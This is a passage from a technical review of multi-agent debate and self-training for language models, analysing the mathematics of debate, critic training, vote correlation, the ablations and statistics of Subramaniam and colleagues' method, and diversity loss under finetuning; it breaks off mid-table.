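Choi and colleagues checked the result by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on professional medicine questions stayed within 0.2 points of 80.2%. They describe the results overall as essentially flat, but accuracy changed considerably in some cases. The same model's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds.

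They also repeated single debate rounds five times from the same starting point, using formal logic questions and agents that read only some of the other agents' responses. In six such comparisons, average accuracy changed by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The martingale is a reasonable approximation there, but the larger changes elsewhere suggest that agents sometimes do more than count each other's answers.

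In one variant of debate, Choi and colleagues kept an agent's answer fixed once it was correct, while agents with wrong answers could still revise. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody could use this variant in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answers, but it shows how much agents could gain if they abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones. Critic training is supposed to teach this skill.

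### When one good argument outweighs the count

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by treating messages as evidence of varying strength. They studied language models that grade or compare answers, but their mathematics applies to debate more generally.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate the assumptions as follows:

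- A hidden concept, roughly an understanding of the question, determines how an agent responds. Once the concept is fixed, the wording of the question and the earlier messages make no further difference.
- At least one first response fits the true concept better than it fits any other. This response is called a correct seed.
- Some further technical conditions hold, which Yoa and colleagues describe as mild.

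Under these conditions, the outcome of the debate is more likely to be correct than a majority vote over the first responses.

An agent in this model weighs each possible concept by how well it explains everything written so far. If θ is a concept, x the question and z₁ to z_N the responses, then the weight of θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(z_N | θ).

In the earlier question about the discounted shirt, the right concept is that the discount applies to the original price, which gives $100. The wrong concept is that adding 20% to the sale price undoes the discount, which gives $96. Suppose an agent initially finds the two concepts equally plausible, then reads two solutions ending in $96 and one ending in $100.

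Each of the two $96 solutions is three times as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one, so together they favour the wrong concept by 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. The $100 solution checks that 20% off $100 leaves $80, which makes it 20 times as likely under the right concept. The overall odds are therefore 20 to 9 in favour of $100, a probability of about 69%, whereas a vote would have chosen $96.

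If the $100 solution left out the check, it might be only five times as likely under the right concept. The odds would then be 5 to 9, and the agent would give $100 a probability of 36%. A correct seed always makes the right answer more likely, but in this example a weak one isn't enough to overcome two wrong solutions.

The calculation also depends on the two $96 solutions being independent evidence. Copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason, in which case the second solution adds little to the first. If the agent counted them as one solution, the weaker $100 solution would win by 5 to 3. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) analyses debate with a similar formula and raises the same concern: diverse responses can strengthen a correct hypothesis, but correlated ones can entrench a shared misconception.

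Yoa and colleagues argue that the results of Choi and Hu are compatible because they describe different situations. Debate is neutral on average when similar agents exchange answers symmetrically, but it can correct mistakes when some response carries unusually informative evidence. In practice, it is hard to tell which situation applies to a given question, because a group can't check whether it has a correct seed without already knowing the answer.

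Yoa and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as a clue. In their system, one agent answers first and consults another only if it seems unsure. They prove that the gain in accuracy is at least

(share of questions on which it is unsure) × (chance that a consulted agent supplies a correct seed) × (improvement from reading one).

If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting others does no harm when none of them has a correct seed. Du and colleagues (2023) found that some debates converged on wrong answers, so this assumption can fail.

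### Critics that add evidence of their own

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting model to include agents that check what they read. An agent still adds one to its counts for each answer it reads, but it then adds a fixed amount from its own assessment of the arguments. The paper calls this assessment private critique.

Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer, and let m be the total amount that its critique adds. The critique advantage is

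δ = (expected amount the critique adds to the right answer) − m × p.

If the critique merely repeats the agent's existing belief, δ is zero. It is positive when the critique favours the right answer more than the agent already did. When the agents are as accurate on average as those they read, the expected belief after one round is

p + δ / (new total of the counts).

With δ = 0, this is the martingale again. For example, with a positive δ, an agent with counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one might read three answers from agents like itself. On average, these add 1.8 to the right answer's count and 1.2 to the wrong one's. The agent's critique adds another 2, which brings the total to 15.

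| How the critique divides its 2 counts (right, wrong) | δ | Expected belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 0.4 | 0.4 | 62.7% |
| 1.2, 0.8 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 0.8, 1.2 | −0.4 | 57.3% |

A critic therefore has to favour the right answer meaningfully more than the current belief does, but it doesn't have to be reliable on every question.

#### Diminishing returns

A constant advantage helps less in each round. In the example, every round adds 5 to the agent's total count, so the same δ of 0.4 is divided by 15, then 20, then 25. Expected belief rises by 2.7 percentage points in the first round, 2.0 in the second and 1.6 in the third, and would reach about 73% after ten rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

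The advantage itself must also shrink as the agent improves. A critique worth 2 counts can't add more than 2 to the right answer, so δ can't exceed 2 × (1 − p). The maximum is 0.8 at a belief of 60% and 0.2 at 90%.

These diminishing returns occur across debate rounds within one question. They don't explain why self-improvement loops stall over training iterations, because training can change δ. The original method also usually has only two debate rounds, so its critics can revise only once, in the round where critique helps most.

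#### Critique that favours the wrong answer

The formula can describe a shift toward a wrong answer as well as toward a right one. Liu and colleagues describe five agents asked to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. Some of them then gave only the coefficient of k, which is 2, as the answer. After reading one another's solutions, more agents switched to this wrong answer. The wrong solutions were much longer than the right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their length gave them too much influence.

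Critics that learn from wrong majority answers could also develop a negative advantage on similar questions. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training with known answers, which raised the net share of agents making helpful revisions from 2.0% to 7.2% on average. Their formula shows what successful critic training must achieve but does not guarantee that training on a majority vote will achieve it.

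### How many votes three agents are worth

Even good critics gain little from voting if they all make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues measure this with an effective number of voters,

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r),

where N is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their answers. With r = 0, the agents' answers are independent and all N votes count in full. With r = 1, the agents always agree and are worth one vote.

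For three agents with r = 0.5, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 means that any two of them are both right on 48% of questions, compared with 36% if they were independent.

Adding agents doesn't help much when they are this similar. With r = 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7 independent votes and a hundred count as just under 2. The effective number of votes can never exceed 1/r, so making agents less alike can help more than adding copies.

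The formula comes from an upper limit on how often a vote goes wrong, and that limit is loose for small groups. With two possible answers and agents that are right 60% of the time, an effective number of 1.5 gives a limit far above 100%, which rules nothing out. Choi and colleagues have a tighter guarantee for independent voters. For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, also with two possible answers, it guarantees that the vote is right at least 5.8% of the time, but the actual figure is 64.8%. Both results are mainly useful for large groups.

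A higher effective number doesn't always mean a more accurate vote either. In the earlier example where exactly two of three solvers are wrong on 60% of questions, the correlation between any two is only about 0.17, so the three are worth 2.25 votes. But their vote is less accurate than that of three identical solvers, which are worth only one. The vote's accuracy depends on how often at least two of the three are wrong, and the correlation between pairs doesn't determine that.

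Liu and colleagues combine their two results to explain why debates often improve at first and then get worse. In early rounds, critique still changes the agents' beliefs, and their answers are fairly independent. Later, critique has less effect, and the agents have read so much of the same text that their votes become more alike. This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if critique became less accurate as debates went on.

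In the method of Subramaniam and colleagues, only the critics vote in the last round, so the final answer depends on the correlation between critics. Diverse generators don't guarantee that this correlation is low. Three critics that read summaries of mostly the same answers may well agree even if the generators were independent. This does no harm if they agree because each has identified the right answer, but if they agree because of a shared weakness, using three critics is little better than using one.

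### Where a gain over voting comes from

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two jobs by comparing a system's final answers with a simple vote over the agents' first answers, before any debate. Each question belongs to one of three groups: the vote is right, the vote is wrong but some agent has the right answer, or no agent has it. They call the share of questions in the second group recoverable headroom, because a system could get these right by choosing better among the answers it already has.

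The gain over voting is then

headroom recovered + new correct answers − correct votes spoiled.

New correct answers are correct answers that the debate produces but no agent gave at first. Spoiled votes are questions that a vote would have got right but the debate gets wrong. The formula is exact because every question on which the results of the vote and the debate differ falls under one of its terms.

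Suppose three generators answer 100 questions. A vote over their first answers is right on 60. On another 20, one generator is right but is outvoted, and on the last 20 nobody is right. The critics then do the following:

| Group | Questions | What the critics do | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 60 | Spoil 10% | −6 |
| Vote wrong, right answer available | 20 | Recover 60% | +12 |
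| No right answer available | 20 | Find one for 10% | +2 |

The gain is 12 + 2 − 6 = 8, so the final score is 68. If the critics had spoiled 14 more correct votes, debate would have been worse than voting despite recovering most of the headroom. Because the vote is often right to begin with, even a low rate of spoiling affects many questions.

#### Separating the generators from the critics

The generators determine how many questions fall into each group, and the critics determine what happens to those questions. Suppose a more diverse set of generators gets only 50 questions right by voting, but leaves 40 with recoverable headroom and 10 with no right answer. At least one generator is now right on 90 questions, compared with 80 before. The next table compares both sets when the critics recover either 20% or 60% of the headroom and the other two rates stay at 10%.

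| Generators | Vote over first answers | Final score with weak critics (20%) | Final score with strong critics (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Diverse | 50 | 54 | 70 |

Diversity lowers the final score from 60 to 54 with weak critics but raises it from 68 to 70 with strong ones. More diverse answers are therefore useful only if the critics can make up for the votes lost to diversity. The specialists in the earlier table are an extreme case. They have full coverage, but a vote is right on only 33% of questions, which leaves the other 67% as headroom.

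Reporting only the gain over voting can also mislead. With strong critics, the diverse generators gain 20 points and the similar ones gain 8, but their final scores differ by only 2. The diverse generators gain more mostly because their voting score is lower to begin with.

The decomposition measures these effects but doesn't explain them. In practice, the critics' rates may change with the generators, because a question that only one generator can solve may also be hard for a critic to check. The formula also doesn't depend on where the headroom comes from, so a single model that gives more varied answers could supply it just as well as separately trained copies.

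#### What it takes to recover a right answer

Zhao and colleagues also work out when a correct minority answer can win. Like Liu and colleagues, they add a critic's evidence to the counts. The right answer overtakes the leading wrong answer only if

extra evidence for the right answer − extra evidence for the wrong answer > the wrong answer's existing lead.

The existing lead includes both the number of agents who gave each answer and the critic's own initial preference.

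In the shirt example, two generators answer $96 and one gives the correct answer, $100. If the critic has no initial preference, $96 leads by one vote, so $100 wins only if checking the solutions favours it by more than one vote's worth of evidence. A critique that divides 2 counts into 1.4 for $100 and 0.6 for $96 has a positive advantage, because 70% of the counts go to $100, which had only a third of the votes. But the difference is only 0.8, so $96 still leads. A division of 1.6 and 0.4 would put $100 ahead.

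Choi's and Hu's mathematical models disagree mainly about whether real language models do more than count answers, and Zhao and colleagues tested this directly. They used Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, without training either as a critic. For each model, they chose 50 debates from each of two sets of multiple-choice questions, all with at least one right and one wrong first answer. They kept those answers fixed and changed only the arguments that an agent read.

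One test used a correct argument and a wrong one of equal length, with every stated answer removed from both, so that the agent could follow the reasoning but not count answers. Both models still leaned more towards the right answer after reading the correct argument, on both sets of questions. This is good evidence that the models don't only count answers, although it doesn't show that the effect is usually strong enough to overturn a majority.

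Another test compared the effect of a correct response from an actual debate with that of short messages supporting the right answer. The typical response had the effect of about two such messages on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and more than three on a set covering several academic subjects. A single good solution can therefore count for more than one vote, as the theory of Hu and colleagues requires.

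The headroom for better voting disappears during a debate. In one of Zhao and colleagues' groups of four Qwen3-4B agents, at least one agent had the right answer to 84.0% of questions at the start, but to only 76.3% after five further rounds. Voting accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over the same rounds, so a better voting method could no longer improve the result. The agents had come to agree, partly by adopting right answers and partly by abandoning them.

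In the method of Subramaniam and colleagues, recovered headroom affects training as well as the final score. In the 100-question example, debate labels 68 questions correctly, compared with 60 for a vote over the first answers. On the 12 recovered questions, the one generator that was right keeps its solution as a training example. Whether a specialised generator can keep learning from the questions that only it answers correctly therefore depends on the critics, starting in the first training iteration, when the critics are still untrained.

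## Accuracy in the original experiments and what each part adds

Subramaniam and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Phi-3, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion) as base models. Most of the results come from GSM8K, the first three of MATH's five difficulty levels, and randomly generated arithmetic expressions of the form a + b × c + d − e × f, where each letter is a number up to 30.

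Each test had 500 questions, except that GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 from GSM8K. Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for the usual three generators, three critics and two debate rounds, after one training iteration. They compared the trained system with five alternatives:

- The base model, answering once.
- A majority vote among three untrained copies.
- Debate among three untrained copies, also with two debate rounds.
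- STaR, which trains one model using known answers and repeats until the training stops making progress.
- Majority finetuning, which trains one model on answers that match a majority vote, then takes a vote over the trained model's answers.

Untrained debate is the most useful comparison because it produces six answers per question, as the trained system does, so a difference between the two should come from training. The votes used only three answers, and the experiments didn't include a vote with the same computing budget as a debate.

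All four models are now old, and much smaller ones do better. LLaMA-3 scored 24.4% on a sample from all five levels of MATH. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used by Pulici and colleagues scored 69.9% on MATH-500, another sample from the same benchmark. Even small models have little room left to improve on GSM8K. In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already gone through some reinforcement learning scored about 90% to 91% in debates.

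Newer work uses harder questions. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) uses problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. Its system of three Qwen3 agents, with 4 billion parameters each, scored 78.1% on the AMC and 49.2% on the AIME before any training. The original results are still useful for comparing methods on the same model, but a five-point gain for Mistral or GPT-3.5 may not carry over to models that already reason at length and check their own work.

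### Results after one training iteration

The trained system had the highest score for every base model on every set of questions. These are the results on MATH, in percent:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8 ± 2.3 | 45.6 ± 2.1 | 16.6 ± 1.2 | 46.8 ± 2.2 |
| Majority vote | 51.4 ± 2.2 | 47.2 ± 1.8 | 16.8 ± 1.3 | 47.2 ± 2.2 |
| Untrained debate | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 53.4 ± 2.3 | 18.2 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 2.2 |
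| STaR | 53.0 ± 2.2 | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 17.8 ± 1.2 | not reported |
| Majority finetuning | 53.4 ± 2.2 | 48.6 ± 2.2 | 18.9 ± 1.4 | 52.2 ± 2.2 |
| Separately trained generators and critics | 60.6 ± 2.2 | 58.8 ± 2.2 | 22.5 ± 1.9 | 57.4 ± 2.2 |

Averaged over the four base models, accuracy was 39.0% for a single answer, 44.7% for untrained debate and 49.8% for the trained system. Debate alone accounts for about half of the total improvement. Training raised accuracy over untrained debate by 4.9, 5.4, 4.3 and 5.8 points on the individual models.

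Subramaniam and colleagues point out that their method beats STaR without using known answers and after only one training iteration. However, debate without finetuning also beats STaR on MATH for all three models with a STaR result. When they removed the debate and had a single finetuned model answer directly, it scored 0.6 to 4.1 points below STaR each time. The advantage over STaR on MATH therefore seems to come largely from holding a debate at test time, and known answers were probably still the better training signal.

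On GSM8K, the gains over untrained debate ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 10.2 for LLaMA-3, which rose from 78.4% to 88.6%. On arithmetic, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 points. GPT-3.5 had almost no room to improve there, since its untrained debates were already right on 98.2% of questions.

#### Could the gains be chance?

The ± figures are standard errors, which measure how much a score would typically vary across different random sets of test questions. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 2.2 points, their difference has a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points.

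With that much noise, two equally good methods would score at least 2 points apart about half the time, and at least 5 points apart about one time in nine. None of the four MATH gains over untrained debate reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Together they are more convincing, with an average gain of 5.1 points and a standard error of about 1.5. The trained system also scores higher in all twelve combinations of model and question set. The largest of the twelve gains, LLaMA-3's on GSM8K, is more than four standard errors from zero on its own.

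This calculation is probably too strict, because the methods answered the same test questions. Suppose two systems differ on 75 of the 500 questions, with the better one right on 50 and the other right on 25. The gap is 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. If they differ on 225 questions, split 125 to 100, the gap is still 5 points but the standard error is about 3.0. We would need the results for each question to know which case applies, and the published tables give only totals.

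The standard errors also leave out variation in training. Training all six copies again with different random samples would change the scores even on the same test questions. Samanta and colleagues trained models on debate answers three times in each setting. With ordinary finetuning, the standard deviation across runs was between 0.6 and 3.1 points, so a gain of 2 points in a single run is weak evidence.

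### Five training iterations

Repeated training is the main test of whether separate copies keep improving after a single model stops. Subramaniam and colleagues ran five training iterations on MATH. Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% after the first iteration to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. LLaMA-3 also kept improving, both on questions from difficulty levels 1 to 3 and on questions from all five levels.

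Accuracy with single-agent finetuning peaked after the first training iteration and then declined. The proposed explanation is that the model came to produce only a small range of responses and overfitted to them.

The five-iteration system's reported advantage over the best baseline is 12.6 points with Phi-3 and about 9.3 points with Mistral. This comparison favors the method, because the best baseline for Phi-3 was untrained debate, and for Mistral it was majority finetuning, which had one round of training against the system's five. Single-agent finetuning at its peak would be a fairer baseline. If that peak is close to the scores in the one-iteration ablations, 56.8% for Phi-3 and 19.2% for Mistral, the advantage is still about 9 points for each model, or roughly three standard errors. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the full method does something a single finetuned model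 does not.

The evidence that every iteration helps is weaker. After the first iteration, Phi-3 gained an average of 1.8 points per iteration and Mistral 1.4, both less than the standard error of a single score. The total rise is a little over two standard errors for each model. Accuracy probably rose over the five iterations, but the data can't show whether it rose steadily or was already levelling off by the fourth.

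It is also unclear what kept the system improving. It differed from single-agent finetuning in at least three ways:

- Its generators trained on separate answers.
- It had critics that trained specifically on revisions.
- Each copy trained on fewer examples per iteration. Pooling three agents' answers gives one model about three times as many examples as a single generator gets. If the number of passes through the data was the same, the single model also took about three times as many training steps on the same 500 questions.

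The third difference could make a single model overfit sooner even if diversity had no effect. Two simple checks would be to train the single model on a random third of the pooled answers and to run five iterations without trained critics. The published ablations cover only one training iteration, so they can't distinguish between these explanations for the longer improvement.

### More agents, harder questions and another subject

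Subramaniam and colleagues repeated the one-iteration comparison in several other settings. The first two rows of the next table show results with five generators and five critics on the easier MATH questions, and the other two show results with the usual number of agents. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Test | Untrained debate | Majority finetuning | Full method | Gain over debate |
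|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH levels 1–3, GPT-3.5, five pairs | 58.2 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 4.6 |
| MATH levels 1–3, Phi-3, five pairs | 55.2 | 53.2 | 60.4 | 5.2 |
| MATH all levels, LLaMA-3 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 4.4 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 3.0 |

Using five pairs instead of three added 2.2 points to the trained system with GPT-3.5 and 1.6 with Phi-3. It added slightly more to untrained debate, 2.5 and 1.8 points, so the gain from training stayed about the same. If more copies had produced more useful specialisation, we might expect that gain to grow. These two comparisons show no sign of this, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

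The method improves accuracy about as much on the full range of MATH questions as on the easier levels, so it isn't limited to problems the model can mostly solve already. The MMLU result is less certain because the three-point difference is about one standard error and comes from a single model.

#### Transfer to questions of a different kind

Another set of tests measured Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K after training on other kinds of questions. In the first version, the copies trained on MATH, while the trained baselines learned from GSM8K questions. On 100 GSM8K questions, the full method scored 54%, untrained debate 51%, STaR 48% and majority finetuning 45%. The full method's lead over debate was only three questions.

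The larger versions had 1,000 test questions. After training on MATH, the full method scored 53.0%, against 49.7% for untrained debate and 42.1% for the base model. After training on arithmetic, it scored 53.3%. Subramaniam and colleagues describe both results as significantly better than all baselines, but the leads over untrained debate are only about one and a half standard errors. Still, training on one set of questions didn't damage performance on another.

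It is surprising that training on arithmetic raised the GSM8K score as much as training on MATH did. The majority answers from Mistral's debates served as labels, and before training, those debates were right on 19.6% of arithmetic test questions. If they did about as well on the training questions, roughly four out of five labels were wrong. The share of bad training examples was probably lower, since questions on which the agents agree supply more examples and are more often answered correctly, but the copies must still have trained on a great deal of incorrect arithmetic.

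Mistral may have learned habits that help with any question, such as completing its working, stating the final answer in a form the scoring program can parse, or using the other agents' answers. That would also help explain why its MATH score improved even though it got only 18.2% of those questions right in debates before training. If so, part of the measured improvement has little to do with better mathematics or more diverse reasoning.

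### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. The following ablations each used a single training iteration. Scores are for MATH, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four models.

| System | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 | 49.8 |
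| No summaries | 51.7 | 55.0 | 20.2 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| No critics, only trained generators | 50.8 | 56.6 | 19.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| One finetuned model playing every agent | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 | 46.3 |
| One finetuned model, no debate | 48.9 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 48.8 | 41.3 |
| Untrained debate, for comparison | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 44.7 |

Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that summaries, debate, separate training and combining generators with critics all contribute, because accuracy falls whenever one of them is missing. The table generally supports this, but some parts add more than others, and some seem to work only together.

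#### Summaries and debate

Removing summaries and giving each agent the full text of the others' answers lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average, as much as training had raised it. With GPT-3.5 the loss was 8.9 points, which left the trained system below untrained debate. On MATH, the improvement from summaries was one of the largest effects in the ablations, although Pulici and colleagues described it as modest when explaining why they left summaries out.

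The untrained debates also appear to have used summaries, since the paper's general description of debate includes them. If so, a trained system without summaries did no better on average than an untrained system with them. One reason might be that models this old handled long inputs poorly, as Du and colleagues had found. Newer models may depend less on summaries.

Removing debate from the single finetuned model lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on average. With untrained models, debate was 5.8 points more accurate than a single answer. Finetuning a single model on its group's answers therefore didn't replace debate. By contrast, Huang and colleagues, who used a much larger model and more samples per training question, had found that finetuning nearly replaced voting.

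#### Separate generators without critics

With all four base models, separately trained generators without trained critics scored no better on MATH than one finetuned model debating with copies of itself, a revealing result that gets little attention in the paper. The scores, with the separately trained generators first, were 50.8 against 56.8, 56.6 against 56.8, 19.0 against 19.2, and 50.5 against 52.4.

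On average the separate generators were 2.1 points behind, with a standard error of about 1.5. There may therefore be no real difference, but separate generators alone seem unlikely to add more than about one point. On arithmetic and GSM8K, the two systems were less than a point apart in seven of the eight comparisons, and the single model was ahead by 2.2 points in the eighth.

The full method beat the single finetuned model by 3.5 points on average and led in all twelve combinations of model and question set, so separate training helped when it included critics. The simplest reading is that most of this early gain came from teaching some copies to revise answers, and that differences among the generators contributed little. It is also possible that the generators became usefully different, but the system couldn't pick out the better answers without trained critics.

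An additional experiment could tell these apart. Arranged by who writes the first answers and who revises them, the average MATH scores are:

| | No specially trained critics | Trained critics |
|---|---|---|
| One finetuned model writes all first answers | 46.3 | not tested |
| Separately trained generators write them | 44.2 | 49.8 |

The missing system would use one shared generator and three trained critics. If it scored close to 50%, separate generators would be unnecessary, at least in the first training iteration. If it scored closer to 46%, the critics would need diverse generators to be effective. A single critic model that plays all three critics would also be worth testing, since the ablations don't show that the critics need to differ.

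The result without critics calls for caution because the description of this ablation is unclear about the second debate round. The generators may have revised their answers after seeing each other's, or the system may have only voted on their first answers. If it only voted, the generators were at a disadvantage, because the single finetuned model could revise its answers.

The other reason is that the copies start out identical, so any benefit from specialisation should be small after one training iteration and might grow later. The ablation is therefore good evidence that diversity among generators doesn't explain the one-iteration gains in the main results, but much weaker evidence about the gains between the first and fifth iterations.

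#### Labels instead of separate training

A simpler way to make agents differ is to tell each one which agent it is. Subramaniam and colleagues started each prompt with a label such as GEN1 or CRIT1 and a sentence describing that agent's task. A generator, for example, was told that it was responsible for creating a solution. With LLaMA-3 on MATH, this approach scored 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary debate and 57.4% for the full method.

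Labels alone did not improve accuracy here. But this version seems to have relied on the prompt without finetuning, so the 6.6-point gap to the full method combines the effects of training and separate weights. A closer test of separate weights would finetune one model on the examples from all six agents, each labeled with its agent. The model could then learn six roles while sharing everything it learned about mathematics across them, and users would need to store only one set of weights.

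### Problems with the reported figures

Some of the reported standard errors can't be right. The full method scored 88.6% on GSM8K with both Phi-3 and LLaMA-3, each on 500 questions, but the standard error is 1.42 points for one and 1.77 for the other. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives √(0.886 × 0.114 / 500), or 1.42 points. Mistral's 22.6% on arithmetic has a standard error of 0.97 in the main results and 1.87 in the ablations. The formula gives 1.87, so that result is less precise than the main table implies.

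Some scores also can't come from a single pass over 500 questions, where every score would be a multiple of 0.2%. Examples are GPT-3.5's 55.73% in untrained debate and Mistral's 22.5% with the full method. These might be averages over several runs, or the scoring program may have left out answers it couldn't parse. Either would be harmless if it applied to every method equally.

According to a note to the results, the GPT-3.5 test on GSM8K used 1,000 questions so that the error bars would not overlap. This suggests that the experimenters chose the size of the test with the results in view, which makes a favourable result more likely to appear convincing. The larger sample does give a more precise estimate, but the bars for the full method (85.6 ± 1.1) still overlap with those for majority finetuning (83.7 ± 1.2) and only just clear those for untrained debate (83.3 ± 1.2).

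Baselines also differ between experiments. Untrained Mistral scored 35.6% on GSM8K in the main results and 42.1% in the larger transfer test. If only the choice of questions differed, a gap that wide would occur about once in 70 times, so a change in the prompt, the sampling settings or the scoring program is a more likely cause. Comparisons within one experiment should be more reliable than comparisons between experiments, because every method in an experiment presumably used the same settings.

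These problems don't consistently favour the method, and correcting the errors wouldn't reverse any ranking in the main results. But differences of two or three points deserve little weight as a result, and most differences between neighbouring ablations are that small.

Later experiments handle the same difficulty differently. Pulici and colleagues evaluated each model with ten random seeds, which let them detect a gain of only 2.0 points, from 39.9% to 41.9% averaged over five benchmarks. Li and colleagues reported single training runs and took each score from the best checkpoint, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good.

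### The lack of an independent replication

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the original method. Later papers cite it and borrow from it but don't rerun it. Pulici and colleagues adapted it, but their seven main baselines are all other models built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. Li and colleagues discuss it as earlier work and compare their own system with an untrained version of itself.

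Samanta and colleagues ran the closest outside test, using plain finetuning on debate answers as a baseline for their reinforcement-learning methods. They had three copies of a model debate for two rounds, then finetuned one shared model on the final responses that matched the majority answer. Copies of the finetuned model then debated 500 test questions. This baseline resembles single-agent finetuning, so it tests the training data from debates but not the use of separately trained copies or trained critics.

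The results were mostly small. The following figures give the change in accuracy, in points, relative to debate among untrained copies:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | +4.7 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | −2.5 | −1.0 | +18.5 |
| Phi, 4 billion | +1.1 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | −7.7 | −0.5 |

Accuracy rose in seven cases and fell in five. The average change on MATH was 1.2 points, close to the 1.6 points that single-agent finetuning added to untrained debate in the original experiments. In both studies, training one shared model once on its own debates did little to improve its accuracy in later debates on MATH.

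Samanta and colleagues used different settings, which could have affected their results. They limited responses to 256 tokens, stored the weights at reduced precision and trained only small adapters instead of the full models. The large gain on MathQA and the large loss on GSM8K also show that the same method can perform very differently across models and benchmarks. A replication of the full method would need separate generators and trained critics, several training runs, and preferably a newer base model on questions it can't already solve.

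## Measuring whether the answers stay different

Subramaniam and colleagues say single-agent finetuning stops improving early because the model's answers become more similar. They measured response diversity over several training iterations and concluded that training the models separately prevents this. The strength of their explanation depends first on whether ordinary finetuning makes a model's answers less diverse.

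### Does finetuning narrow a model's answers?

The most direct counts come from Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They finetuned Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. At several points in training they sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K test question and measured three things:

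- the share of distinct final answers among the 100
- the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations
- the average similarity of the answers' embeddings (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content should get similar lists)

The second measure comes closest to counting different solution methods. For the earlier pencil question, 3 × 5 = 15 followed by 15 − 3 = 12 is one sequence, and 5 − 1 = 4 followed by 3 × 4 = 12 is another, regardless of how the solver words them.

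On all three measures, the answers became less varied as finetuning went on. The accuracy of a single answer kept rising, but pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, peaked early for k = 4 and k = 32.

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@2 is 75%. After narrowing, it always gets the first question right and always gets the second wrong. Its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@2 is now also 50%, because a second try only repeats the first. Dang and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

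average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2),

where m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the error rate across questions. For k = 2 the formula is exact. In the example, m is 0.5 both times, while v rises from 0 to 0.25.

That experiment used prepared solutions as finetuning data, not the model's own answers. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) tracked a self-training loop in which Mistral-7B learned over six iterations to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones. Diversity fell steadily in both wording and embeddings. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) reports narrower outputs after finetuning in several model families.

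Dang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason, based on a very simple reinforcement learning setting. A model repeatedly chooses among several equally good methods and one bad one, and each success makes the chosen method more probable. Small leads therefore grow, as in the earlier model of specialisation, and Dang and colleagues prove that the model eventually uses only one good method. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this, but the good methods then keep their original proportions, so training never adds variety.

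In such a setting, training separate copies can preserve variety across the group even though each copy narrows. If a model starts with two equally good methods, training leaves it with one. Three copies trained separately would each end up with one method, but the chance that all three settle on the same one is 1 in 4.

### Why some models show no collapse

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked whether pass@k fell in four published models and found no consistent drop. The first three models below were trained with reinforcement learning, and the fourth was trained on a stronger model's solutions. Each cell gives the change in pass@1, then pass@10, in points, compared with the model before that training.

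| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
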